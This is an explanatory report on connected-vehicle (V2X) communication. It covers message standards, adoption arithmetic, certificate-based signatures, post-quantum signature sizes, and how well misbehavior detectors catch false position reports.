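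European and American messages both include the vehicle's length, so a converter can correct the position. It can also rescale speed and heading, but it can't supply messages that were never sent. A European car driving straight at a steady 20 km/h sends a message every 4 m, or every 0.72 seconds. An American car would send seven in that time, so software written for American messages might treat the gap as a radio failure.

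The American message format, called the Basic Safety Message, is still used now that C-V2X radios have replaced DSRC. NHTSA specified the message's content separately from the radio in its 2017 proposal in the Federal Register, and C-V2X cars can send the same message that DSRC cars did. An automaker changing radios therefore does not have to redesign the software that interprets status messages.

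### Why maneuver messages are less settled

The fields of a status message describe physical quantities such as speed. Engineers may choose different units for speed, but they agree on what it is, and they can check the reported value on a test track. They have no such independent way to check a maneuver message, because it describes a plan.

When a car sends its planned path for the next five seconds, one automaker may mean it as a forecast that the car will revise whenever traffic changes, while another may mean it as a commitment that other cars can rely on. The coordinates look the same in both cases, so the standard has to specify which is meant. It also has to specify which cars must answer a request, how long the sender should wait, what silence means and how a car withdraws once a maneuver has begun. Researchers do not even agree on whether consent needs a separate message, as the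 explicit and implicit protocols described earlier show.

Each automaker's planning software also limits which maneuvers its cars can accept. Software that keeps larger safety margins may always reject the gaps that another make's software regularly offers, so two cars could follow the protocol perfectly and still never complete a merge.

Maneuver messages may also have to wait while higher-priority messages use the channel. Under the FCC's C-V2X rules, messages that protect life take priority over other public safety messages, and everything else comes last. The supplier Bosch told the FCC that platooning (close following in a group) and timed movement through intersections are useful but not strictly safety-of-life functions. If the FCC agrees, requests to coordinate may get the lowest priority in a band that is now less than half its original width.

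### What interoperability tests have covered

Equipment from different suppliers has done well in tests of the lower communication layers. At a C-V2X test event that ETSI and 5GAA held in Málaga in December 2019, more than nine in ten tests between different suppliers' equipment succeeded. Some failures are expected, because engineers come to these events partly to find and fix faults. But the tests mostly check whether one device can read another's messages. They provide little evidence about whether two makers' planning software will respond to a message in compatible ways.

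The number of pairs to test grows quickly with the number of makers. Ten makers form 45 pairs, and a major software update by one of them means repeating the nine tests that involve it.

In 2024, US officials were still deciding what test result would show that cars of different makes can understand each other. The U.S. Department of Transportation promised a "detailed and testable definition" of interoperability, and procedures for testing it, in *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), its national plan for deploying vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. By 2028, the department wants three device suppliers and two automakers to show that their products work together in everyday use.

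### The adoption arithmetic

Two cars can communicate directly only if both have V2V. If 30% of cars are equipped and cars meet at random, the share of pairs that can communicate is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the equipped cars are split evenly between two incompatible radios, each radio is in 15% of cars, and the share falls to 0.15² + 0.15², or 4.5%.

More pairs of cars can communicate if some cars have both radios. If a share *a* of all cars has only the first radio, *b* has only the second and *c* has both, the share of pairs that can communicate is (*a* + *b* + *c*)² − 2*ab*. Here 2*ab* is the share of pairs in which each car has only the radio that the other lacks.

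| Cars equipped | Radios | Pairs that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | One type | 9% |
| 30% | Two types, split evenly | 4.5% |
| 30% | A third of them with each type alone, a third with both | 7% |
| 60% | One type | 36% |
| 71% | One type | 50% |

If the waiting car at the junction is equipped, there is a 30% chance that the hidden car can send it a message it can read when all equipped cars use one type of radio, and a 15% chance if two types are in use. Either way, the waiting car will get no readable message from most cars that come up behind the truck.

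Doubling the number of equipped cars quadruples the number of pairs that can communicate, so the first buyers get very little for their money. NHTSA based its case for a mandate mainly on this problem. Part of the benefit also goes to the occupants of other equipped cars, so too few people will buy equipped cars without a mandate.

Even a mandate works slowly. If owners replaced a fifteenth of all cars each year and every car they scrapped lacked V2V, NHTSA's three-year phase-in would have equipped 15% of cars by the end of the third year. Only about 2% of pairs of cars could then have communicated, because both cars need V2V. Reaching half of all pairs would have taken a little over eleven years.

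Cars do not meet at random, so in some places compatible cars meet more often than their share of all cars would suggest. A robotaxi company that runs hundreds of identical cars in one city could have them coordinate with each other from the first day. Roadside equipment also helps, because a traffic signal with V2X can communicate with every car that has a matching radio. If 30% of cars have one, the signal can reach 30% of cars, while only 9% of randomly chosen pairs of cars could communicate with each other.

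### Targets and progress

The 2024 plan relies heavily on roadside equipment. Its targets are aspirational, with no mandate and no dedicated funding.

| | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Traffic signals with V2X in the 75 largest metro areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| All US intersections with V2X | No target | 40% | 75% |
| Vehicles | Two automakers producing or committed to C-V2X vehicles | Five models | Six automakers and 20 models |

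The plan sets no target for the share of cars on the road with V2X, and the adoption calculation depends on that share. Twenty models could account for millions of cars or very few. An agency could meet every target for intersections while most pairs of cars still couldn't communicate.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major crashes, has long wanted more than this. In 2013 it recommended that NHTSA develop performance standards for the technology and then require it in all new highway vehicles. Even so, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the final plan "a vital first step," The Public's Radio reported.

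Roger Lanctot, a consultant, was more skeptical in Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?*. He objected mainly that the timelines came with no funding beyond about $60 million in one-time grants. He expected automakers to play a "you-go-first game," since Volkswagen, Toyota and General Motors had each taken early steps and no rival had followed. The U.S. Department of Transportation gives a higher figure of about $200 million in active grant projects, but that is still only 3% of the $6.5 billion that ITS America estimates a national deployment would cost.

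The FCC finished its C-V2X rules in November 2024, meeting one of the government's short-term targets about three months after the plan came out. Progress on the road has been slower. In 2025 Atlanta became the first "Day One Deployment District," where companies demonstrated C-V2X in live city traffic. 5GAA's announcement, *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone* (2025), describes automakers as still moving from pilot projects toward production-ready designs, even though 5GAA has every reason to present the industry's progress favorably. ITS America's *V2X & Connected Transportation* still lists interoperability and deployment at scale among the association's aims for 2026.

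The outcome of an earlier voluntary pledge is also discouraging. According to ITS America, automakers pledged in 2020 to deploy at least five million V2X devices in vehicles and infrastructure within five years. The FCC cut the band later that year, which changed the terms, but automakers were still working on pilots when the five years ended.

### One mandated standard, or competition

The US record supports the argument for a mandate. Automakers had a reserved band for 20 years and a published radio standard for about the last ten, but almost none put DSRC into their cars. The first automaker to install it pays for a radio in every car, but its customers benefit little until other automakers follow. A mandate removes that disadvantage by requiring all automakers to install radios together. It also prevents a split between incompatible radios, which halves the number of pairs of cars able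 to communicate.

Supporters of competition can point to the same history. If NHTSA had finished its rule in 2019, every new light vehicle from 2023 would have carried a radio for DSRC, the technology that the FCC is now retiring. Cars last 15 years or more, and a mandate fixes their hardware at whatever was available when the regulator wrote the rule. The 5G version of C-V2X, which lets receivers acknowledge group messages, might have been kept out of the market if every new radio had to work with DSRC.

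That objection is weaker than it looks, because the FCC took the spectrum away largely on the grounds that hardly anyone was using DSRC. If millions of cars had used it, the FCC might well have left the band alone, and an older radio that most cars share would be more useful at a junction than a better one that few cars have. The argument for competition is stronger for maneuver messages, because nobody yet knows which rules for consent and withdrawal work best, and a mandate now would probably lock in the wrong ones.

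Current US policy falls between the two positions. The FCC has ended competition between DSRC and C-V2X, but it has not chosen a generation of C-V2X, and nobody has to install either technology. In its 2017 proposal, NHTSA also asked for comments on an "if-equipped" rule, which would let automakers leave V2V out but require any car that has it to follow a common standard. In the 30% example, such a rule would keep the share of car pairs that can communicate at 9% instead of 4.5%, at no cost to automakers that leave V2V out. It would do little to get the other 70% of cars equipped.

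## What digital signatures prove about a message

A car that can read a message still has to decide whether to believe it, because anyone with a suitable radio can transmit a well-formed status message for a car that does not exist. The US standard IEEE 1609.2 therefore requires senders to attach a digital signature to every status message, and European cars sign theirs in much the same way. IEEE, the engineering society that publishes the standard, lists a 2025 edition of it and a 2026 edition of the companion standard on managing certificates.

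### How a car signs

Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, describe the message format. For the hidden car behind the truck, signing works like this:

1. The car has a key pair. The private key is a secret number, which the car should keep in secure hardware. The public key is a point on an elliptic curve called P-256, which the car calculates from the private key. Calculating the private key from the public one should take more computing power than any attacker has.
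2. The car also has a certificate from a recognized authority. This contains the public key, the types of message the car may send, the dates and region in which the certificate is valid, and the authority's own signature.
3. For each message, the car adds a header with the message type and the time and place of sending.
4. It condenses the header and content into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines this with the private key to produce a 64-byte signature.
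5. It attaches the full certificate to every fifth message. The other four carry an 8-byte digest that identifies the certificate.

The status data take up 39 bytes. The header, signature and digest bring the message to 139 bytes, and a message with the full certificate is 301 bytes. The car transmits 171 bytes per message on average.

### What the receiver checks

| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
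| The signature matches the content and the public key | Altering a genuine message, or signing without the private key |
| The certificate leads back to a trusted authority | Inventing a car with a homemade certificate |
| The certificate covers this type of message | A car posing as a traffic signal |
| The certificate is valid here and now, and nobody has revoked it | Using expired or withdrawn credentials |
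| The time and place of sending are plausible | Replaying old or distant messages |

The last check is necessary because a recording of a genuine message has a valid signature. If an attacker records the hidden car's messages and transmits them an hour later, the time in the header will be an hour old, and changing it would invalidate the signature. If an attacker relays a message to another street within a fraction of a second, the message may pass the time check, but the position in it will be far from the receiver. The time check also requires the receiver's clock to be correct.

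A car cannot check a sender's signature until it has the sender's full certificate. If the first message it decodes carries only a digest of the certificate, the full certificate may not arrive until four messages later. That is a wait of 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 m. If the message with the certificate is lost, the wait is another half second longer.

### Authorities and pseudonyms

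*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) presents the US design for issuing certificates. A root authority certifies intermediate authorities, which certify the authorities that deal with cars. The receiver of a message follows this chain back to a root it already trusts. A new car first gets an enrollment certificate, which works like a passport and lets it request the certificates it will use on the road.

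If a car signed every message with the same certificate, roadside receivers across a city could track it by its public key. Cars therefore use pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier, and switch between them, for example every five minutes. This is meant to make it hard to link messages recorded in distant places. An eavesdropper who stays within range can still follow a car by the path it broadcasts. Brecht and colleagues recommend giving each car at least 20 certificates a week and a supply that lasts one to three years. At 20 a week, 300 million vehicles would need about 300 billion certificates a year.

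A car that requested each certificate separately would have to upload more than a thousand public keys a year. With butterfly key expansion, it uploads only one. The car picks a secret number *a* and sends a registration authority the point *A* = *aG*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. It also sends a function *f* that turns a counter *i* into a random-looking number. The registration authority can then calculate as many public keys *A* + *f*(*i*)*G* as it needs, but only the car can calculate the matching private keys, *a* + *f*(*i*).

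The authority that issues the certificates then adds a random number *c* of its own, so the final public key is *A* + *f*(*i*)*G* + *cG*. It encrypts the certificate and *c* so that only the car can read them. The two authorities would have to collude to track anyone, because the registration authority knows which car made the request but never sees the final keys, and the issuing authority sees the keys but doesn't know which car they belong to.

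### One car posing as twenty

Giving each car several certificates protects privacy, but it also makes a Sybil attack possible, in which one car poses as many. An attacker whose car has 20 valid certificates can sign messages as 20 different cars. At the junction, the attacker could report a stream of nonexistent traffic that keeps the waiting car from ever turning. The attacker could also send 20 matching reports that the road is clear, and a receiver that counts certificates would treat them as coming from 20 separate cars.

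An earlier US trial used consecutive certificates that were each valid for five minutes, so a car had only one identity at a time. But each car needed 105,120 certificates a year, and more than 95% would have expired unused because most cars are parked most of the day. Brecht and colleagues judged the storage too expensive and accepted some risk of Sybil attacks instead.

The registration authority limits the damage by issuing each car only one set of certificates per period. If each set contains 20 certificates, an attacker who wants 200 identities must compromise ten cars. Secure hardware could also refuse to switch certificates too often, though this would not stop an attacker who had extracted the keys. Signals from 20 invented cars that share one antenna all come from the same place, which plausibility checks may detect.

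### Removing a bad sender

If a central authority concludes from other cars' reports that a car is faulty or dishonest, it can revoke the car's certificates by adding them to a revocation list. Receivers reject messages signed with a listed certificate. Revoking a three-year supply of certificates, at 20 a week, would take 3,120 entries for a single car.

Brecht and colleagues reduce this with linkage values, which are calculated from secret seeds held by two separate authorities and included in the certificates. To revoke a car's certificates, the system publishes the car's seeds for the current period. Receivers can then calculate its linkage values for that period and all later ones, but not earlier ones, so its past trips stay private.

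Revocation still takes time because somebody has to notice and report the problem, the authority has to decide whether to revoke, and the new list has to reach every receiver. Most cars cannot connect often, so the US design also allows distribution by roadside units and satellite radio. A receiver that never gets the new list could keep accepting the revoked car's messages until the car's certificates expire, up to three years later.

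Storage can also limit revocation. The design lets a receiver with little memory keep only the most important entries on the revocation list, as long as it has room for at least 10,000. That is enough for one in 30,000 of 300 million vehicles. If one in a thousand had a fault serious enough for revocation, the full list would have 300,000 entries.

The alternative is to give each car enough certificates for a short period and refuse to renew them for bad senders. With a month's supply, a bad car would run out within a month, even if no receiver ever got a list of revoked certificates. But an honest car that failed to connect for a month would also run out.

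### Trust between certificate systems

A certificate is only useful to receivers that trust its root. In the US design, organizations called electors decide which roots to trust. A quorum of electors must sign a ballot to add or remove a root, and every car receives the ballot.

The electors could add a European root in the same way, if the cars could also process European certificates. The harder part is that American cars would then accept every sender the European authorities had certified. They would depend on those authorities to test equipment properly, protect their keys and act on reports of bad senders, and they would need the authorities' revocation data. China uses its own elliptic curve and hash function, so an American car would need additional software to check a Chinese signature.

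The same problem can arise within one country if automakers use different certificate providers. If a receiver trusts five root authorities, a thief needs only one of their private keys to create fake cars whose messages pass every check.

### How many signatures a car has to check

On the ten-lane road described earlier, 240 cars are within 300 m of a given point. If each sends ten messages a second, a receiver that decodes them all has 2,400 signatures to check per second, which leaves 0.42 ms for each. The SAE congestion rule would lengthen the interval between each car's messages to 320 ms, because about 80 of those cars are within 100 m of each other. That would reduce the load to 750 signatures a second, or 1.3 ms for each.

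A desktop processor core can check a P-256 signature in roughly a tenth of a millisecond. A small embedded processor may take several milliseconds, so a V2X unit for dense traffic generally needs a dedicated chip.

A cheaper unit could check only some messages, such as one in five chosen at random, and accept the rest. A single forged message would then have an 80% chance of being accepted, and a series of ten would have about an 11% chance of escaping every check. The attacker needs no certificate, because they can copy the digest from a genuine car's messages. If the receiver ignores any sender that fails a check, the attacker can also use forged messages to make it ignore the genuine car.

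Checking the messages that matter most makes more sense. In a system that only warns drivers, the receiving unit can check a signature only when the message would trigger a warning, since other messages have no effect. But an attacker can flood the unit with forged messages that predict a collision, and a genuine one then has to wait in the queue to be checked.

This method also checks the wrong messages when an autonomous car uses messages to drive less cautiously. If an attacker forges a message that the hidden car is braking to a stop, the message triggers no check because it indicates no collision, but it could cause the waiting car to pull out. A car that uses messages this way has to check every message that affects its decision, including those that indicate no collision.

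### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones and forge any P-256 signature. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacement schemes that rely on different mathematics but produce much larger signatures. Abrar and colleagues calculated how each scheme would affect a status message.

| Scheme | Signature | Public key | Message with digest | Message with certificate |
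|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256, in use today | 64 bytes | 65 bytes | 139 bytes | 301 bytes |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 897 bytes | 741 bytes | 1,735 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | 2,495 bytes | 3,904 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | 7,931 bytes | 8,060 bytes |

Under SAE's settings for C-V2X, a single transmission can hold at most 2,481 bytes. A message signed with ML-DSA-44 exceeds this limit by 14 bytes even without a certificate. A message signed with Falcon-512 fits, but it takes up seven of the ten subchannels with a certificate, or four with a digest of the certificate instead. A message signed with P-256 needs one or two subchannels at the same data rate.

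Abrar and colleagues simulated an urban intersection at six traffic densities and measured how many messages reached a roadside unit. With a clear line of sight, messages signed with P-256 met the 90% delivery target at up to 30 vehicles per kilometer, while those signed with Falcon-512 met it only at 10. Neither scheme met the target when buildings blocked the signal. The simulator left out one-shot transmissions and repeats, so the comparison between the schemes is more reliable than the absolute figures.

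In *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026), the average delay with Falcon-512 signatures was only about 52 ms, so computing time was not the main problem. The paper also found that checking an ML-DSA-44 signature took less than half as long as creating one, which suits cars because they check far more signatures than they create.

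Certificates are a particular weakness of Falcon-512. In the simulation, cars usually reserved only enough room for a message with a digest, so they had to split each message with a certificate over two transmissions. If each part has an independent 10% chance of failing, the receiver loses 19% of the messages with certificates. Without the certificate, it cannot check messages that carry only a digest.

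Several recent proposals try to reduce this size. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) examines hybrid certificates, which an authority signs with one scheme while the car signs its messages with another. Only the hybrids that use Falcon could stay within a limit of 1,400 bytes. If the authority uses Falcon-512 and the car keeps P-256, the signature and public key in the certificate take up about 700 bytes. An attacker with a large quantum computer could still break the car's own key, but would have to do so during the week in which it is valid.

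*A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) draws on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a sender prove that it holds something without transmitting it. A signed European status message takes 1,644 bytes with this scheme, compared with 6,516 with ML-DSA-44 and 2,765 with Falcon-512. That would fit into one C-V2X transmission under SAE's settings, but it exceeds the 1,400-byte limit and is more than five times the size of today's largest American status message.

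### Did the discoveries of 2026 break today's signatures?

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency urged operators of US national security systems, for which it sets cryptographic rules, to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies as well as the existing concern about quantum computers (NSA, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's quantum-resistant standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat.

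P-256 is probably among the weakened algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and it might have singled out the same curves without a new attack. *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a later New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the flaw is in elliptic curve cryptography. This supports Valsorda's reading but does not establish how much weaker P-256 is.

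Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, describes a rumor that breaking a P-256 key takes about 2<sup>85</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. Cook estimates that this would cost around $100 million per key, give or take a factor of ten. At that price, hardly anyone would break a pseudonym key that expires within a week. An authority's key would be a far better target, because whoever had it could issue valid certificates for any number of invented cars. If the rumor is true, authorities that use P-256 need to replace their keys well before individual cars do.

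Switching to P-384 would be the easiest stopgap. By Abrar and colleagues' method, a status message with a full certificate would grow from 301 bytes to about 365. Under the rumored attack, P-384 would be as strong as P-256 was supposed to be. Valsorda accepts P-384 only as an interim measure, because attacks tend to improve and a quantum computer would break it too.

A lasting replacement is harder to find. The NSA's rules for national security systems allow ML-DSA for general use, but messages signed with it are too large for the C-V2X transmissions that American cars use. Messages signed with Falcon-512 do fit, but NIST had not finished the Falcon standard when Abrar and colleagues submitted their study in July 2026. At that time, no commercial V2X unit supported any quantum-resistant scheme in its production software, and cars sold now may be on the road for 15 years.

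### Correctly signed and wrong

Even an unforgeable signature would show only that a recognized key signed the message. The car's security hardware signs whatever position the software gives it, so a faulty satellite receiver or an insider who has tampered with the software can produce a false message with a valid signature.

Brecht and colleagues report a risk assessment of the US certificate system, which concluded that even an attacker who hacked the system would pose no direct risk to life. The assessment assumed that messages would only warn the driver and would never control the car. That assumption no longer holds if the waiting car at the junction turns across the oncoming lane because of a signed message.

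## Detecting false reports from authenticated cars

Suppose the waiting car at the junction receives a correctly signed message that puts the hidden car 300 m away. The waiting car uses misbehavior detection to decide whether to rely on that position. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) defines misbehavior as sending data that differs from reality by more than the accepted margin of error, whether deliberately or not.

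### Six checks on a status message

The simplest check uses physical limits. A receiver can reject a message that reports a speed of 500 km/h or a position beyond the range of its radio. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) tested a range check with limits from 100 to 800 m. Such a check catches a car that claims to be 5 km away, but misses one whose reported position is 200 m off and still within range. A tight limit also rejects genuine messages, because radio range varies greatly with the surroundings.

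They also tested a rule that flags any unknown sender whose first message comes from close by, reasoning that real cars approach from a distance. It performed badly. At the junction it could do harm, because the truck may block the hidden car's early messages, and the rule would then flag the car when its first message gets through.

The next check is consistency over time. The receiver divides the distance between two reported positions by the time between them and compares the result with the reported speed. This catches a car that reports 100 km/h while its position stays the same. It misses a car that adds the same error to every position, because the false track still has the right speed and shape. It can also flag cars whose reports are accurate. If a car brakes at 5 m/s² and sends one message a second, its average speed between two messages is 2.5 m/s higher than the speed it reports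 in the second. That difference is as large as the strictest tolerance in the test. At ten messages a second, it is only 0.25 m/s.

Two cars cannot occupy the same space, so a receiver can also check whether reported cars overlap. It draws a rectangle for each sender from the reported position, heading and size. This catches an invented car placed on top of a real one that is broadcasting, but misses an invented car in an empty gap. An overlap doesn't show which of the two reports is wrong, and both senders may be honest. Cars 1.8 m wide in the middle of neighboring 3.5 m lanes are 1.7 m apart, so a satellite positioning error of 2 m is enough to make their rectangles overlap.

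The car's own sensors provide stronger evidence, because the sender does not control them. If a message reports a car 40 m ahead on a clear road and the radar and cameras detect nothing there, the message is probably false. But the sensors can't expose an invented car behind a truck, where the receiving car most needs help. The radio signal still provides some evidence there, and 5GAA points out that its physical properties can be harder to tamper with than the message content. A very strong signal from a car that reports being 300 m away is suspicious, but a weak signal proves little, since the truck may have weakened it.

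Other senders may have a better view. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that if a car claims to be within another car's field of view, the other car should detect it. A conflict with several cars is stronger evidence of a false report than a conflict with one. If two cars on the side road can see behind the truck and report an empty lane, the waiting car has good reason to doubt a message from a car there. The check misses an invented car if no other equipped car can see the place where it claims to be. It can also fail if one attacker uses several certificates to pose as all the witnesses.

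The last kind of check is a learned classifier, a program that finds patterns in examples of true and false messages instead of following rules written by an engineer. Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno's *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks* describes one that examines five consecutive messages from a sender. It subtracts the first message from the other four so that it learns how cars move rather than where they are. On recorded data, it correctly identified 99.7% of message groups with random positions. It did worse when a car repeated data received from a neighbor, labeling 6% of those groups genuine. Replayed data are harder to detect because they describe a real car's motion.

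### False hazard warnings

A hazard warning is harder to check than a status message, because it may be a single message about a place the receiver cannot see. The European reporting specification, ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), gives example detectors for both types of message.

A receiver can check a hard-braking warning against the speed in the sender's status messages. This catches a false warning if the sender still reports a steady speed, but not if the sender falsifies both to match. For a warning about a broken-down vehicle in the lane, the receiver can check whether other cars report driving through that spot at normal speed. This takes time because only cars with V2V send reports. If a car passes every three seconds and 30% of cars have V2V, an equipped car passes about every ten seconds.

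A false warning can also cause traffic conditions that seem to confirm it. If cars slow down after receiving a false warning of a traffic jam, their accurate status messages will show slow traffic at that place. A receiver that counts those messages as independent evidence will rate the warning as more likely to be true.

Filtering can also cause crashes if it discards a genuine emergency warning. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes that the car accept, drop or quarantine each message within 10 milliseconds and pass doubtful ones to a roadside unit, which has up to 50 more milliseconds to compare evidence from several vehicles. The proposal is untested and requires a roadside unit within range. Without one, the car has to decide for itself how hard to brake in response to an unconfirmed warning.

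### The VeReMi dataset

Researchers need labeled examples of false messages to compare detectors, and most use VeReMi, the Vehicular Reference Misbehavior Dataset. The original version came from 225 simulations of traffic in part of Luxembourg, each lasting 100 seconds with 35 to 519 vehicles. In each simulation, a share of the cars sent one kind of false position: a fixed position, the true position plus a fixed offset, a random position, the true position plus a random offset, or a position that gradually stopped changing. Every car logged the messages it received, and a separate file recorded the ground truth.

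A detector can be scored on such data by its precision, the share of flagged messages that are false, and its recall, the share of false messages that it flags. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that no check did well on both measures for every kind of falsehood. The range check worked well against fixed and random positions. The speed check did surprisingly well against random offsets but very poorly against fixed ones. A third check, which flags cars that have barely moved, had a precision of 0.3 against fixed offsets in dense traffic. Since 30% of the cars were attackers, it did no better than picking messages at random.

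VeReMi's *Datasets* lists a second and a third version. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) gives the number of attack types and the share of attackers in the second version. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | Luxembourg | Luxembourg | Ingolstadt, city and highway |
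| Types of attack | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Cars that attack | 10%, 20% or 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Realistic sensor errors | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2026 version uses different parts of the city for training and testing, so a classifier cannot score well by learning the local streets. Its attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version, which suggests many published scores are too high.

### A learned detector with missing data

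In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (September 2026), Sedar and Kalalas tested a detector on the 2020 version of VeReMi with some of the data missing. The detector learns by reinforcement. It labels messages one after another, gaining points for correct labels and losing points for errors, with a larger penalty for missing a false message than for raising a false alarm. They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and gave both methods the same recent messages.

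The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For the "20% missing" columns, Sedar and Kalalas removed values completely at random.

| What the sender falsifies | Reinforcement learning, complete data | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete data | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
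| Fixed offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Reinforcement learning did better than XGBoost on all five types of false report when the data were complete. With a fifth of the values missing, it was still clearly better on three types, while XGBoost was slightly better on the other two. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can mislead because a detector that never flags anything is 70% accurate when 70% of messages are genuine. On fixed-position reports, the detector was still 82% accurate with an F1 score of 0.58.

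Sedar and Kalalas then simulated an attacker who fills the gaps with ordinary-looking values so that false messages pass as genuine. They ran this test only on random speeds, where the two methods had scored about the same. With 1% of the values missing, the attacker got past the reinforcement-learning detector in 72% to 74% of attempts, and past XGBoost in less than 5%. With 20% missing at random, the figures were 58% and 35%.

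When the attacker instead suppressed values in complete data, the order reversed, and the reinforcement-learning detector did better than XGBoost. At the highest intensity, its F1 score fell to 0.93, while XGBoost's fell to 0.83. Neither method is safer against every attacker, and the scores on ordinary missing data would not have predicted which one would fail. The attacker in these tests could alter the data that the detector examines. Signatures stop outsiders from altering messages in transit, so in practice the attacker would have to be a dishonest sender or have access to the detector's computer.

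### What simulated attacks cannot show

Many of the simulated falsehoods are far larger than an attacker would need. The fixed offset in the original VeReMi shifts a car's reported position by 292 m, but a shift of about 3.5 m is enough to put it in the next lane. Ordinary satellite positioning errors among tall buildings can be that large too, so a detector that flags a 3.5 m shift will also flag many honest cars. The 2026 version labels deviations below a set threshold as legitimate, so its scores don't cover the smallest falsehoods.

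The attackers in recorded data also do not adapt to the detector. A real attacker could learn how the detector works and keep each false report just below its threshold. A test on recorded attacks measures how well a detector handles the false reports that the test's designers thought of, and a real attacker has good reason to try others.

Simulated honest cars may also report their positions more accurately than real ones do. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for connected vehicles, has a project to try two detection algorithms on real roads, including near tall buildings and under trees, where honest cars are most likely to report wrong positions and be flagged for it.

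### Why most alarms can be false

The share of attackers in these datasets is also unrealistically high. VeReMi includes many false messages because training and testing require them, but they should be rare on a real road, so an alarm from the same detector would be more likely to be wrong there.

Suppose a car has 50 neighbors that each send ten messages a second, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages. The car receives 500 messages a second, so the detector raises about five false alarms a second. If one message in 10,000 is false, a false message arrives every 20 seconds on average. Even if the detector catches 95% of these, it catches one about every 21 seconds and raises about 105 false alarms in that time, so fewer than 1% of the messages it flags are false.

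The detector's precision is *qr*/(*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*), where *q* is the share of messages that are false, *r* is the share of false messages it catches, and *f* is the share of genuine messages it wrongly flags. With *q* at 30%, as in the 2020 dataset, the same detector has a precision of 98%. If only one message in 10,000 were false, it would have to flag fewer than about one genuine message in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be correct.

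The classifier that examines five messages at a time wrongly flagged 1.1% of genuine groups in the VeReMi data. With 50 neighbors, it would make 100 decisions a second and raise about one false alarm a second, too many for the car to brake at each one.

### Waiting for more evidence

A receiver can cut false alarms sharply by waiting until its detector has flagged several messages from the same car. Suppose one car in 10,000 sends only false messages, the rest send only genuine ones, and the detector's errors are independent. A false message is 95 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one, so each further flag multiplies the odds that the car is sending false messages by 95.

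| Flags in a row | Chance that the sender is false | Delay at ten messages a second | Delay at one message every 600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | None | None |
| 2 | 47% | 0.1 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 6 m in 0.2 seconds and 33 m in 1.2 seconds, so it goes much farther before the same rule can flag a false report on a crowded channel. A receiver that flags 95% of false messages will flag three in a row only 86% of the time (0.95³), and in the other cases it has to wait longer.

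The independence assumption is doubtful because false alarms, like lost messages, can come in clusters. A car between tall buildings may report a wrong position many times in a row. If a false alarm on one message makes a false alarm on the next 50% likely, an honest car gets three flags in a row with a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400. The chance that a sender with three flags is a false sender then drops from 98.8% to about 3%. A different kind of evidence helps more than repetition of the same kind. For example, a radar scan that finds no car at the reported position is stronger evidence than a third suspicious message.

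Franceschini and colleagues measured how quickly a classifier detected false data in simulated platoons of 4 to 16 vehicles. It checked after every five messages, or every half second, and typically raised an alarm about 0.25 seconds after a vehicle began sending false data. The platoon then widened its gaps and stopped relying on messages. Across eight kinds of false data, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 58% to 2%. When the false data was replayed from one particular neighbor, detection failed or came too late in about 15% of runs, and in a few it took around four seconds.

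The classifier raised no false alarms in these runs, although it had raised some on the VeReMi data. This is probably because the platoons drove on a simulated highway with smooth changes of speed, so little in the honest vehicles' messages looked false.

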